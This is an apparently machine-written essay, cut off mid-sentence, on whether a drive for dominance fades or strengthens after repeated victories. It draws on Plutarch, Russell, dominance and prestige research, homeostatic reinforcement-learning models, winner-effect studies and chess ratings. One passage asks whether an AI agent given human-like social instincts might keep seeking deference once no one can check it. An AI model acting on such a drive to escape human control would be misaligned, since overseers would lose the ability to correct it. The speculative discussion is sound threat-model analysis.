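# Does the drive for dominance fade or grow in an agent that never loses?

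## What would it mean for a drive for dominance to be satisfied?

A dominance drive is a desire to get one's way over others and have them defer, for its own sake and not only for the benefits. Psychologists study it in people, biologists study the related contests for rank in animals, and historians and philosophers have argued about it in rulers since antiquity. They disagree about how success affects it. The drive might fade once an agent's rank is secure, as hunger fades after a meal. Or each victory might strengthen it, so that the agents who win most have the strongest drive.

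Both answers appear in a conversation in Plutarch's *Life of Pyrrhus*, written around the end of the first century AD. Pyrrhus, king of Epirus in north-western Greece, was preparing to invade Italy when his adviser Cineas asked what they would do after defeating the Romans. Pyrrhus said they would take Italy and, when Cineas asked what came next, named Sicily, which was close and badly governed, then Libya and Carthage. After that, nobody would dare resist them, and they could recover Macedonia and rule Greece securely. Cineas asked what they would do once everything was subject to them. Pyrrhus smiled and said they would be at ease, drink every day and enjoy one another's talk. Cineas asked what was stopping them from doing that now. Plutarch writes that Pyrrhus was "more troubled than he was converted", and he went ahead with the invasion.

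Pyrrhus and Cineas both assume that the desire for conquest can be satisfied. Pyrrhus expects satisfaction after his last conquest, while Cineas, who sees conquest as a means to comfort, thinks Pyrrhus could have it already. Plutarch doesn't share their assumption. Shortly before this scene, he describes kings whose greed no sea, mountain or desert can limit, and says that Pyrrhus could have reigned in peace at home but found peace "tedious to the point of nausea". On that reading, Pyrrhus gave wine and talk as his goal only because Cineas pressed him for a reason.

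The anecdote is a moral story written nearly four centuries after the event, and it wouldn't settle the question even if every word were true. Pyrrhus had just lost Macedonia to a rival king, Lysimachus. He never completed the conquests he had planned, so nobody learned what he would have done afterward.

Bertrand Russell (1950), in his Nobel lecture *What Desires Are Politically Important?*, agreed with Plutarch. A boa constrictor that has eaten sleeps until it needs another meal, whereas people have some desires that nothing can fully gratify, and love of power is the strongest of these in the lives of important men. Russell claimed that only omnipotence could satisfy this desire, and also that exercising power strengthens it. His example was the well-to-do ladies before 1914 whose pleasure in ordering servants about grew as they aged. The two claims are distinct, since a desire can be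 endless without getting stronger, or grow for years and still be satisfied eventually. They conflict in the case of an omnipotent agent. By the first claim its desire would be satisfied, but it would also have had more experience of power than anyone, which by the second should have made the desire as strong as it can get. Russell argued from examples and had no measurements, so the lecture doesn't establish which effect would be stronger.

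### Dominance, prestige, power and status

*Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013) compares how different fields use the word "dominance." Biologists mean the fairly stable place in a hierarchy that an animal owes to its past fights. Personality psychologists mean a tendency to behave forcefully and to want control. Evolutionary psychologists mean the deference a person receives because others believe that person can coerce them, and they contrast it with prestige, which is deference to someone worth learning from or having as an ally. The terms "power" and "status" come from social psychology, where the definitions in *Social Hierarchy* (Magee and Galinsky, 2008) are typical.

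| Term | Meaning | What someone who wanted it would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dominance | Deference that others give because they fear coercion | Compliance, willing or not |
| Prestige | Deference that others give freely, for skill or knowledge | Real admiration |
| Power | Control over resources that others value, greater than their control over one's own | The resources; nobody has to act |
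| Status | Respect or admiration in the eyes of others | Other people's good opinion |

Status is the most loosely defined of the four. Evolutionary psychologists treat dominance and prestige as two types of status. *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?* (2015), a review that concludes it is, counts only respect, admiration and voluntary deference as status, which leaves dominance out.

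An agent can also have either power or dominance without the other. Magee and Galinsky's definition of power requires no behaviour from either side, so a manager who hands out desirable projects has power over everyone who wants one, even if nobody ever bows to the manager. An agent could therefore control everything of value and still lack what would satisfy a drive for dominance. Conversely, Cheng and colleagues note that a person with no office or budget can frighten a group of friends into compliance.

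They also put 191 students into 36 groups of strangers, had each group rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the moon, and then had the members rate one another. Members whom the others feared and members whom the others admired both gained influence over the group's decision, but only the admired ones were well liked. Knowing that someone is at the top therefore doesn't tell us how they got there, much less what they wanted.

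*The dominance, prestige, and leadership account of social power motives* (Suessenbach, Loughnan and colleagues, 2019) divides the desire for power into three motives. The dominance motive is a desire to coerce others into doing one's will, the prestige motive a desire for admiration and respect, and the leadership motive a desire to take responsibility in a group and steer it to a common goal. The paper illustrates the corresponding kinds of power with Stalin, Stephen Hawking and Angela Merkel. A model with three separate motives fitted questionnaire answers from 400 people well, while every model with one or two fitted badly. But the motives are only partly separate, because people who scored high on one tended to score fairly high on the others, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5. A common factor, which Suessenbach and colleagues interpret as a general hope of gaining power, accounted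 for nearly half of the variation that the questions shared.

Two of their results matter for any evidence about people at the top. A widely used older questionnaire labelled "dominance" correlated at 0.89 with the leadership motive, so studies that relied on it may have measured mostly the wish to lead. The leadership motive also predicted who held higher rank at work, while the dominance motive predicted retaliation in games about splitting money. People who reach high office may therefore have only an ordinary dominance drive.

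Suessenbach and colleagues call the dominance motive "functionally autonomous". It evolved because dominating others tended to bring benefits, but it now pushes people to dominate even when they gain nothing further by it. An instrumental motive, by contrast, is a desire for something as a means to another end, so someone who seeks office to get a road built has a reason to stop once the road is there. Cineas's argument works on a king whose motive is instrumental, but not on one who enjoys subduing people.

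### Setpoints, ratchets and the winner effect

A drive is an internal push towards some object, and its strength varies with the agent's condition. Hunger builds while the body goes without food, drops after a meal (this drop is called satiation) and returns some hours later. A setpoint is a target level at which a drive switches off, as hunger does at fullness. Body-weight researchers use the word for a longer-term target. According to the review *Molecular Mechanisms Against Successful Weight Loss and Promising Treatment Options in Obesity*, set point theory holds that a dieter who falls below the target weight grows hungrier and burns less energy at rest until the weight returns. *Nutrigenomics of Body Weight Regulation* likens this to cruise control in a car.

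If dominance works this way, a secure rank, meaning a top position that no rival is currently contesting, suppresses the drive as a full stomach suppresses hunger. The drive would still exist, and a challenger would arouse it again.

Researchers disagree even about how body weight is regulated. Müller, Geisler and colleagues (2018), in *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans*, found no consensus among three models: a setpoint; a "settling point", where weight stabilizes because intake and expenditure happen to balance, without any target; and a hybrid with two setpoints between which weight drifts freely. The settling point has a counterpart in politics. A ruler may stop expanding because they are satisfied, or because another province would bring no net gain. The border looks the same in both cases, but if conquest required no effort or resources, only the satisfied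 ruler would still stop there.

The target can also move. Long overeating may shift the weight setpoint upward, and something similar could happen with rank or territory, where the target would rise as the agent gets used to what it has. The mechanism would be habituation, the weakening of a response to a recurring stimulus. A moving setpoint differs from a ratchet, which here means a drive that each victory strengthens and that does not fall back in between. Both produce a conqueror whose campaigns get bigger, so they are hard to tell apart except just after a victory. An agent with a moving setpoint is then content for a while, whereas an agent with a ratchet immediately wants more than before.

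Most of the experimental evidence that could support a ratchet concerns the winner effect, in which winning one contest raises the chance of starting or winning the next. Yan, Smith and colleagues (2024) pooled studies from across the animal kingdom and found that previous winners won about two-thirds of their later fights, compared with the half expected at even odds. A similar effect occurs in people. Smith and Dukas (2024) randomly assigned participants to win or lose a first task, and the winners did better on a second task that was moderately hard for everyone. The effect was larger with a video game than with a reading test. But the study compared winners with losers, so part of the gap could come from losing making people do worse.

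The winner effect doesn't by itself show that the drive for dominance grows, because an animal can win more often without wanting to win any more than it did. *Combat behaviors predictive of fight outcome in Gromphadorhina portentosa*, a paper on fighting cockroaches, gives the two main explanations. Winners may come to rate their own fighting ability higher, or they may give off some signal that deters rivals. If the signal explains the effect, the change that matters is in how the rivals respond. In crickets, at least, the effect depends on the winner's own nervous system, since a drug that blocks receptors for octopamine, a signalling chemical in insects, abolishes it. This doesn't settle whether octopamine makes a cricket keener to fight or only more confident.

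### Never having lost, being unable to lose, and knowing it

The phrase "an agent that never loses" covers three conditions. The agent may never have lost so far. It may be unchallengeable, meaning that no existing rival or coalition could defeat it. Or it may know that it is unchallengeable.

An animal's record of wins and losses can easily misrepresent its strength. *Investigating experiential effects in online chess using a hierarchical Bayesian analysis* describes the usual experiment on winner effects, in which researchers produce a winner by matching an animal with a weaker opponent. That animal has never lost, but a stronger opponent could still beat it. The strongest animal in a group, meanwhile, may have lost badly when it was small, and may still back away from rivals it could now beat, because the effects of losing typically last longer than those of winning.

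*Bayesian updating for self-assessment explains social dominance and winner–loser effects* (Perkes and Laskowski, 2025) treats each fight as evidence that an animal uses to revise its estimate of its own strength. If the winner effect is only this updating, it should fade, because an animal learns less from later victories than from early ones, and an agent already certain of its superiority learns nothing from beating another rival. If each win instead strengthened the drive for dominance itself, the effect would not have this limit.

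The conditions affect the two kinds of drive differently. A drive with a setpoint depends on whether the agent believes its rank is safe, and an agent that nobody could defeat might still worry about imaginary rivals. A ratchet depends on how many victories the agent has had. An agent so strong that nobody challenges it never loses, but it may also go years without winning anything, and its ratchet doesn't move during that time unless it picks fights.

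Every animal or human ruler can eventually be challenged, because all of them sleep and grow old, and human rulers depend on guards. A machine might not have those limits, which is one reason to ask the question about artificial agents. The other reason is that some researchers, including Steven Byrnes, have proposed modelling a learning agent's reward function partly on human social instincts so that the agent would care about people. A reward function is the rule that scores each outcome as better or worse, and it plays the role that innate drives play in an animal. Human social instincts include a liking for deference, which a designer might copy along with the rest. If that liking fades once the agent is dominant, the danger lies mostly in the period when it is gaining power, but if the liking grows, the danger is greatest when nobody is left to check the agent.

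### Rank, and quantities that have no top

Whether a drive for dominance can be satisfied depends on what it tracks as much as on how it responds to success. An agent that ranks first in a group can rise no higher in that group, but it can always gain more followers, territory or displays of deference. Pyrrhus was already first in Epirus, so a pursuit of rank at home doesn't explain his plans. They make sense if he measured his dominance by land, or if he compared himself with the other kings of his day.

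That second possibility makes rank more complicated than it looks. Magee and Galinsky define a hierarchy as an order along some dimension that people value, and several such dimensions can apply at once. A person who is first in one group can therefore look to a larger group or another dimension. Russell tells of the Kaiser, who attended a British naval review and came away wanting a fleet as good as his grandmother's. But this escalation ends once an agent outranks everybody on every dimension it cares about, because it has no higher rank left to seek.

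A drive that tracks a count, such as the number of followers, has no natural end, but it can have a setpoint. A chief might want a thousand followers and not care about the next one. What a drive tracks is therefore separate from how it responds, and "insatiable" can mean that the target keeps moving, that it only moves up, or that no amount is set as enough.

A display of deference such as a bow lasts only a moment, whereas territory stays taken, so an agent that wants deference has to keep getting it, much as it would have to keep eating. The drive could stay equally strong, neither fading nor growing, and the agent might still never leave its subjects alone. Russell says that power over people shows itself in making them do what they would rather not do. On this account, an agent whom everybody obeyed gladly could no longer enjoy showing its power unless it began to demand things that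 people still wanted to refuse.

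## What do the competing models predict for an agent that always wins?

With a formula for the drive for dominance, we can put in an unbroken run of victories and work out how fast the drive changes, where it ends up, and what happens to it once the agent has beaten everyone. Four kinds of formula cover the main possibilities. In the first and simplest, the agent has a fixed target. In the second, the target moves. In the third, each victory adds a little to the drive, and the addition wears off over time. In the fourth, victories change how strong the agent believes it is, but not what it wants.

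Researchers built the target-based formulas to explain eating, drinking and cocaine use. Applying them to dominance requires assuming that the brain treats rank or deference roughly as it treats food.

### A fixed target

In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that an outcome is rewarding because it reduces a bodily need. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into a rule that a learning agent can follow. They describe the state of the body by a list of numbers, such as glucose level and temperature, each with its own setpoint. The drive D is the distance between the current state and the setpoints:

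D = (Σ |sᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current level of variable i, sᵢ is its setpoint, and m and n are constants that shape the curve. The reward for an outcome is how much it lowers D. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the same kind of reward to artificial agents with neural networks.

Suppose a king has six provinces and wants ten, and his drive is the square of the distance from that target (the case with one variable, n = 2 and m = 1). His drive is then 16. Taking a seventh province lowers it to 9, for a reward of 7, and the next three bring rewards of 5, 3 and 1. An eleventh would take him past the target and bring a reward of −1, and a twelfth −3. If he won ten provinces in a single war while he had six, he would be six over the target with a drive of 36, and the reward would be −20. Keramati and Gutkin draw this as an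 inverted U, in which reward rises with the size of a gain up to a point and then falls.

That makes sense for glucose or body temperature, where an excess can kill. It fits dominance less well, because it implies that the king would want to give up his eleventh province. Setting the drive to zero everywhere above the target fixes this, and the rewards then run 7, 5, 3, 1, 0, 0. Both versions exist in models of bodily regulation. In the older models that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, an animal tries to stay above its setpoint, while in their own it tries to stay as close to the setpoint as possible.

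An unexpected cut in dose can distinguish the two models. Suppose an animal presses a lever for 1 gram doses for an hour, and then the dose drops to 0.125 grams without warning. An animal that tries to stay above its setpoint switches at once from a low steady rate of pressing to a high steady rate. An animal that tries to stay close to its setpoint waits as long as it usually does between doses, gets far less than it expected, and presses in a burst to make up the shortfall before settling down.

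An agent that always wins behaves differently under the two versions. If excess is unpleasant, the agent stops at its target and resists further gains, even free ones. If excess merely brings no further reward, the agent is indifferent to it, and any slight advantage from an eleventh province, such as a better harbour, is enough to make it continue. It may also want a few spare provinces in case it loses some, whereas the first kind of agent would find each spare unpleasant.

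Neither version gives the agent a reason to stage contests. One might expect a king at his target to let a province rebel for the pleasure of retaking it. But if he lets two provinces go, his drive rises from 0 to 4, a loss of 4, and he gains the same 4 when he takes them back. Because the gain comes later, it counts for less. Keramati and Gutkin prove this in general. Let each step of delay multiply the value of a reward by γ, a number below 1, and let D₀, D₁ and so on be the drive at successive steps. The agent's total reward is then

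(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change its starting drive, so the only way to raise its total discounted reward is to keep its drive low at every later step. An agent that didn't discount the future (γ = 1) would get the same total from any route between the same two states, so it would have no preference between ruling quietly and putting down a hundred staged rebellions.

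This protection can disappear if victory carries a bonus of its own. To explain why people overeat very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus, T, to the reward each time the animal eats. If drive is the squared distance from the setpoint, the bonus has the same effect as raising the setpoint by T divided by twice the size of the meal. If each conquest adds one province and carries a bonus of 6, the king who wanted ten provinces stops at 13. He is still satiable if he can only conquer, but not if he can also let provinces go. Each time he loses one and retakes it, the changes in drive cancel, apart from the discount, and he keeps the bonus of 6. He can keep collecting reward this way without any growth in his empire or his appetite, as long as his subjects are willing to rebel or he can provoke them into it.

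The model also implies that a victory that brings wealth and safety could make an agent care more about any rank it still lacks, even though its target for rank hasn't changed. When n is larger than m and both exceed 1, a severe need makes satisfying other needs less rewarding, so a starving animal cares little for anything but food. Once the severe need is met, satisfying the others becomes more rewarding. For example, if n = 4 and m = 2, closing a one-unit gap in rank has a reward of 0.12 when the agent is also two units short of food, and a reward of 1 when it has all the food it wants.

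Keramati and Gutkin say their theory covers only rewards with a regulatory system behind them, and that extending it to social rewards "remains a key challenge". Hormones such as leptin, insulin and ghrelin signal to the brain how much fat and sugar the body holds. A setpoint theory of dominance needs a comparable signal for rank or deference. Without one, the agent has nothing to compare with the setpoint.

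### A target that moves

The most fully developed example of a moving setpoint concerns cocaine. In two experiments, rats that could give themselves the drug for one hour a day took a low, stable amount, while rats with six hours a day took more and more, until their intake was 200% greater. Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017), in *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder*, explain the difference by letting the earlier model's setpoint move. Each dose raises it slightly, and time without the drug lowers it back towards its original level.

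In simulations by Keramati and colleagues, the setpoint recovers from a one-hour cocaine session during the 23 hours without the drug. After six-hour sessions the recovery is incomplete, so the setpoint starts a little higher each day and intake escalates. Sessions of about three hours a day, the threshold, would not start an escalation but would keep intake at a level it had already reached. After escalation, the simulated setpoint hadn't fully recovered after five weeks of limited access. The researchers capped the setpoint, reasoning that a biological quantity can't be infinite.

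If victories worked like doses, the number of victories would matter less than the time between them. A ruler who fought one short war every ten years would begin each with about the same setpoint, whereas one who fought every summer would want more each time until his setpoint reached its ceiling. After that, he could keep winning without wanting more. But the parallel may not hold, because the setpoint in the cocaine model moves when the drug causes long-lasting changes in the brain's dopamine system, and winning a battle or being bowed to might not do the same.

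Habituation is the more usual explanation of why people who get more want more, but it doesn't by itself explain an agent that never stops seeking more. If the agent's target only drifts towards what it already has, the agent is content once the two match. For the wanting to return, either the target must settle above the agent's holdings, or satisfaction must depend on improvement rather than on how much the agent has.

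Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, studied agents whose reward depends partly on improvement. They gave simulated learners a reward with three parts, which they could weight differently:

reward = w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − expected r) + w₃ × (r − aspiration)

Here r is the reward the task itself gives. The agent updates its expected r from experience, while the designer sets a fixed aspiration. Agents that compared their results with expectations and aspirations learned faster and collected more r than agents that responded only to r, especially where rewards were rare or the environment kept changing. They were also less happy, if happiness is measured by the reward they felt at each moment. Getting used to success may therefore be useful, which would help explain why people evolved to do it. But agents with too high an aspiration performed badly, and agents choosing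 among many similar options stayed dissatisfied without improving.

Suppose a ruler who adapts to deference receives ten acts of homage a day. His expectation starts at zero and each day closes half the gap between it and what he receives. The homage exceeds his expectation by 10 on the first day, then by 5, 2.5 and 1.25. If he wants a surplus of 5 every day, he needs 5 acts of homage on the first day, 7.5 on the second, 10 on the third, and 2.5 more each day after that. His demands grow without end, although his appetite for a daily surplus of 5 stays the same.

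The same arithmetic limits what he can get out of a staged contest. Under this rule, his total surplus is twice the rise in his expectation, however he spreads it out. If he goes from expecting nothing to expecting a hundred acts of homage a day, his total surplus is 200. If he gives up homage for a month and then demands it back, his expectation returns to where it was, so the pain of the month exactly cancels the pleasure of recovery. He comes out ahead only if his expectation ends higher than it began, which can't happen to an agent that already receives and expects all the deference there is. Its surplus is zero, as it was on the day before its first success.

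### A drive that builds up and wears off

The third kind of formula has no target:

next drive = (1 − d) × drive + g × victories

Gain, g, is how much one victory adds to the drive, and decay, d, is the share of the drive that the agent loses in each period. This equation and the numbers below are illustrative, not measured. If d is 0.2, g is 0.1, and the agent starts with no drive and wins once in every period, its drive is 0.1 after the first victory, 0.18 after the second and 0.244 after the third. The increases shrink because a larger drive loses more in each period. The drive levels off at 0.5, where the decay of 0.2 × 0.5 equals the gain of 0.1, and it never passes that level even if the agent keeps winning.

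The prediction changes if a stronger drive makes the agent seek more contests. Suppose the agent wins 1 + b × drive contests per period, where b is the number of extra victories each unit of drive produces.

| b | Drive after 5 periods | After 10 | After 50 | In the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 | Levels off at 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.99 | Levels off at 1.0 |
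| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 5.00 | Grows by 0.1 a period |
| 3 | 0.61 | 1.59 | 116 | Grows without limit, at a rate approaching 10% a period |

The drive grows without limit when g × b exceeds d, meaning that the extra victories it causes add more drive than decay removes. Below that threshold it levels off at g / (d − g × b). Neither a large gain per victory nor slow decay produces runaway growth unless a stronger drive makes the agent fight more. In the table, the runaway agent's drive after five periods is less than twice that of the agent that later levels off. Ordinary variation between individuals could easily hide that difference, so a short record may not distinguish the two.

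A ratchet is the special case in which d is zero. The drive then rises by 0.1 with every victory even if b is zero, and it grows exponentially if b is positive. The realistic alternative to a ratchet may be a very slow decay, which looks the same for a long time. At d = 0.01 and one victory a period, the drive keeps rising for hundreds of periods before it levels off near 10. Telling the two apart requires measuring how long the effect of a victory lasts.

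Runaway growth also depends on a growing supply of contests to win. In the last row of the table, the agent is winning about 350 contests per period by period 50. If at most ten are available per period, the drive levels off at 5. With no contests, the drive loses a fifth of its strength every period, so it halves in about three periods and falls to about a tenth after ten. The same agent can therefore be close to insatiable while it is conquering and fairly calm a few periods after it has finished.

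Published models of animal hierarchies use much of this arithmetic, but apply it to status and fighting strength. In the model that Eric Bonabeau and colleagues proposed in 1995, reviewed in *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007), agents move around a grid and fight when they meet. Everyone's strength shrinks by a constant fraction at each step. A hierarchy forms only above a critical density of agents. Malarz explains in *Bonabeau model on a fully connected graph* that when fights are rare, differences in strength fade faster than new fights can rebuild them.

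Lacasa and Luque, in *Bonabeau hierarchy models revisited*, derived the threshold by ignoring where agents stand and treating the density as the chance of a fight at each step. A win adds 1 to an agent's status, a defeat subtracts F, and everyone then loses a share μ. For a large group, a hierarchy appears once the chance of a fight exceeds

4μ / (η(1 − μ)(1 + F))

where η measures how strongly a difference in status sways the outcome. With only two agents the threshold is half as high. If status fades by a tenth per step, η is 1 and wins and losses count equally, two agents become unequal once they fight more often than about once in nine steps.

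In the Bonabeau model, status affects the chance of winning a fight but not the number of fights, so the model has no equivalent of b. The status of an agent that won every fight would still level off, at the chance of a fight times (1 − μ) / μ, which is 9 with a fight at every step and a loss of a tenth per step. The model therefore supports the part of the illustration in which the drive reaches a plateau. Runaway growth requires a dominant animal to seek more fights, and the model has no bearing on whether that happens.

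Beating the same rival again may also raise the winner's status less each time. Hickey and Davidsen (2019), in *Self-organization and time-stability of social hierarchies*, distinguish models in which every win adds the same amount from models in which the winner takes a share of the loser's status. They prefer the second kind, because studies of animals show that beating a high-ranking opponent raises an individual's rank more than beating a low-ranking one. If the winner takes a fifth each time, it gains 2 from an opponent with a status of 10, then 1.6, then 1.28, and never more than 10 in total. For some parameter values, the simulated society ends in a state they call totalitarian, with one individual at the top and everyone else's status close to zero.

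Under that rule, g in the equation for the drive shrinks as the opponents weaken. If the agent keeps beating the same opponents, each win adds less to the drive than the last while decay continues, so the drive falls even though the agent is still winning. To sustain the drive, the agent would have to find opponents who still had something to lose.

### Confidence without appetite

All three kinds of formula so far describe a want. The model in Perkes and Laskowski describes what an animal believes about itself, and it gives the animal no reward for winning. Each simulated animal has a size between 1 and 100, which stands for anything that helps it win fights. It can see its opponent's size fairly accurately, with an error of about 3 points, but its own only poorly, with an error of about 20. Before a contest it estimates its chance of winning and invests that much effort, on a scale from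 0 to 1. Its performance is then a weighted sum:

performance = 0.7 × (size / 100) + 0.3 × effort

The weaker performer wins with a probability of ½ × (lower performance / higher performance)^6.3, so upsets become rare as the gap widens.

Suppose an animal of size 50 believes that it is 60. When it meets an opponent of size 50, it puts its chance of winning at 78% and invests an effort of 0.78. The opponent judges the contest even and invests 0.5. By the equations in the paper, the overconfident animal then wins about 81% of the time, though the two are equally strong. This can produce a winner effect, because winning raises the animal's estimate of itself, a higher estimate makes it try harder, and trying harder makes it more likely to win the next fight.

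After each contest the animal revises its estimate by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

P(my size is x, given that I won) = P(I would win at size x) × P(my size is x) / P(I win)

The first factor on the right determines how much a win changes the belief. An animal of almost any size would beat a tiny opponent, so that factor is about the same for every x and the belief hardly changes. A small animal would probably lose to a larger opponent, so a win shifts the belief upward. Perkes and Laskowski call this the discrepancy effect. In their simulations, wins over opponents of size 60 raised a size-50 animal's estimate of its own size more than wins over equals did, and wins over opponents of size 40 raised it less.

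The other signature is the certainty effect. Perkes and Laskowski gave simulated animals between 0 and 50 earlier contests that alternated between wins over smaller opponents and losses to larger ones. These contests left the animals' estimates of themselves about the same but made them surer of those estimates. Each animal then had one predetermined win and fought a new opponent of its own size. The more earlier contests an animal had fought, the less that win raised its chance of beating the new opponent.

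Neither effect appears under linear updating, a simpler rule that many older models use. Under this rule, a win raises an animal's estimate of its own size by an amount that depends only on how far the estimate is from the largest possible size, regardless of the opponent. If the largest possible size is 100 and each win moves the estimate a tenth of the remaining way, an animal of size 50 that keeps beating much weaker opponents will raise its estimate from 50 to 55, 59.5 and 63.6, and eventually close to 100. A Bayesian animal with the same record keeps an estimate close to its true size. Perkes and Laskowski argue that an experiment that found no certainty effect would be strong evidence against the Bayesian account, but that finding one wouldn't prove it, since a linear rule that also took account of experience could produce the same effect. Their evidence comes from simulations, and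 although they describe what to look for in real animals, they don't report any tests on them.

Ratings in chess work on the same principle as the discrepancy effect. In the Elo system a player gains K × (1 − expected score) for a win, and the expected score depends on the player's lead in rating:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead / 400))

With K = 32, a win earns 16 points against an equal, 2.9 with a lead of 400, and 0.3 with a lead of 800. The rating has no ceiling, but progress becomes so slow that it hardly matters. A player who kept beating an opponent whose rating stayed fixed would be about 900 points ahead after a thousand wins and about 2,100 ahead after a million.

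Chess also provides a real example of a guaranteed minimum gain for every win. Until October 2025, the international federation, FIDE, treated any rating gap above 400 points as exactly 400. According to ChessBase's *FIDE changes rating regulations* (2025), Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world, gained nine points by winning 11 games out of 11 against players rated 2250 or lower. FIDE then dropped the rule for everyone rated 2650 or above, about 70 players. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) describes the practice the change discourages, which players call "farming". *October 2025 FIDE Ratings* (2025) reports that Nakamura needed the games to meet a minimum of 40 for a qualifying place and that the points were incidental, so his streak is not good evidence of an insatiable drive to win. But the old rule had the same structure as a ratchet, with a fixed gain per win,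 no decay, and a practically unlimited supply of weak opponents.

In Perkes and Laskowski's model, confidence has an upper limit, since effort can't exceed 1 and an animal can't be more than certain of winning. That holds as long as winning doesn't change the animal's actual strength. When a win also added to an animal's size, groups of identical animals formed ranks, which they hadn't done before, and Bayesian updating made the ranking sharper. An agent that grows stronger with every conquest keeps learning, correctly, that it is stronger than it thought, because each win makes its previous estimate out of date. Its effort against a given rival still can't exceed 1.

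None of this shows whether the agent wants another contest, because the program decides which simulated animals meet. Perkes and Laskowski suggest that animals rewarded for learning their own strength would put extra effort into contests from which they could learn a lot. That motive would fade as the agent became sure of its superiority. Confidence can also make an agent fight more often without increasing its desire to fight, since contests are less taxing when opponents yield quickly. In the simulations, contests became less taxing as the animals learned their own strength and the smaller ones yielded sooner.

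### What happens when the rivals run out

The models are hardest to tell apart while an agent is still beating real opponents, because most of them allow it to become more aggressive for a time. Their predictions diverge once no opponents are left, and diverge further if the agent can create new contests, for example by releasing territory, arming a subordinate or provoking a revolt.

| Model | While rivals remain | When none remain | When the agent can create contests |
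| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed setpoint, excess punished | Fights up to its target, then avoids further gains | No drive while it stays at the target | Creates none, because the loss outweighs the later recovery |
| Fixed setpoint, excess pays nothing | Fights up to its target; beyond it, expands only for other reasons | No drive while it stays at or above the target | Gains nothing from them |
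| Fixed setpoint plus a bonus for each victory | Goes past the target by a fixed amount | Would still enjoy winning but has nobody to beat | Creates them without end |
| Moving setpoint | Wants more after each gain, up to any ceiling on the target | Satisfaction wears off; the target falls back or settles at what the agent has | Gains only from contests that leave it with more than before |
| Accumulation with decay | Levels off if g × b is below d; otherwise grows until rivals run short | Fades, halving in about three periods at d = 0.2 | Levels off or runs away by the same condition, limited only by how many contests it can make |
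| Ratchet (no decay) | Grows with every victory | Stays at the height it reached | Grows without limit |
| Self-assessment | Grows more confident, then learns little from further wins; appetite unchanged | Confidence and appetite both stay as they were | Learns nothing from beating weak opponents; an opponent that might win would still be informative |

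## How long does the effect of one victory last?

In the accumulation formula, the drive's rate of decay strongly affects what happens to an agent that always wins. Experiments rarely measure the drive itself. Biologists and psychologists have mostly timed how long a victory changes the winner's testosterone and its success in the next contest. Their estimates range from under an hour to more than a month.

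### Testosterone after a win

In 1976 the sociologist Allan Mazur proposed that levels of the hormone testosterone follow status, rising after a victory and falling after a defeat. In the account he later developed with Alan Booth, the rise also encourages the winner to compete again and to defend its new rank. If that is right, testosterone could make a winner seek more contests, which is the condition for runaway growth in the accumulation formula.

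Mazur started from studies of male rhesus monkeys, whose testosterone rose markedly after they won fights and fell after they lost. In 1980 he and Lamb reported a similar difference between male tennis players who had won decisively and those who had lost. But exercise also raises testosterone, and winners and losers may not exert themselves equally. To address this, Gladue and colleagues had men compete at a reaction-time task in 1989 and decided the results at random. The winners still ended with more testosterone than the losers.

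*Effects of competition outcome on testosterone concentrations in humans* (Geniole, Bird and colleagues, 2016) pooled 60 comparisons of winners and losers, with more than 2,500 participants. Testosterone rose more in winners than in losers, or fell less, by a small margin of 0.20 standard deviations. In *The role of social status and testosterone in human conspicuous consumption*, a study of 156 people, the average level was about 150 picograms per millilitre and the standard deviation about 41, so a difference of 0.20 standard deviations would be about 8 picograms per millilitre, or roughly 5% of the average. The contest in that study had no detectable effect on testosterone. The winners' average fell by 1 picogram per millilitre and the losers' rose by 2.

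Results also vary widely between the comparisons behind the pooled average. One comparison of 27 men gave a difference of 2.78 standard deviations in the winners' favour, and one of 34 women gave 1.95 in the losers' favour. Geniole and colleagues found an average of 0.43 in studies outside the laboratory, such as at sports venues, and 0.08 inside it. Ten years earlier, John Archer's review of 12 comparisons had found a higher average in the laboratory (0.38) than in sport (0.05).

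The timing of the first sample may explain some of this. The average difference was 0.38 (after a correction for studies that may have gone unpublished) in studies that took that sample more than ten minutes before the contest, and 0.09 in studies that took it later. Testosterone may change in anticipation of a contest, in which case a sample taken just before the start isn't a true baseline. But studies outside the laboratory also tended to take the first sample early, so it's hard to separate the effects of timing and setting.

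These figures don't show when testosterone returns to its earlier level. Wherever they could, Geniole and colleagues used samples from immediately before and after the contest, which measure how much testosterone rose, not how long it stayed high. The baseline also shifts because testosterone declines over the day. In *Endocrine and aggressive responses to competition*, testosterone fell throughout the session, probably for that reason, and winning men didn't differ significantly from losing men in either individual or team contests. In *Threat perception and familiarity moderate the androgen response to competition in women*, a small study with a second sample taken 20 minutes after the contest, testosterone rose significantly only in the losers.

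The hormonal change may outlast its supposed effect on performance. *Carpe diem*, a study of college baseball, cites hormonal changes that lasted into the following day. It also examines series of games between the same two teams. One team won every game unusually often when the series was played on one day, but not when it was spread over several. This suggests that the winner effect was gone by the next morning. But games on the same day also share weather and injuries, so some of those sweeps may have nothing to do with the experience of winning.

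### From under an hour to a month

A strong animal tends to win its second fight anyway, so a researcher timing the winner effect first has to arrange a victory that doesn't depend on strength. Chase, Bartolomeo and Dugatkin (1994), in *Aggressive interactions and inter-contest interval*, selected winners at random among pumpkinseed sunfish and then staged a second contest after one of three intervals. The effect lasted more than 15 minutes but less than 60. Kozlowski, McIntyre and Moore, in *The Winning Effect in Agnostic Encounters of Crayfish*, also varied the delay and found that the advantage disappeared after 40 to 60 minutes.

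Lan and Hsu (2011), in *Prior contest experience exerts a long-term influence*, found traces of a contest a month later. Their animal was the mangrove killifish, a small species made up almost entirely of hermaphrodites that fertilize their own eggs. They raised 960 of these fish in isolation and gave each one three experiences:

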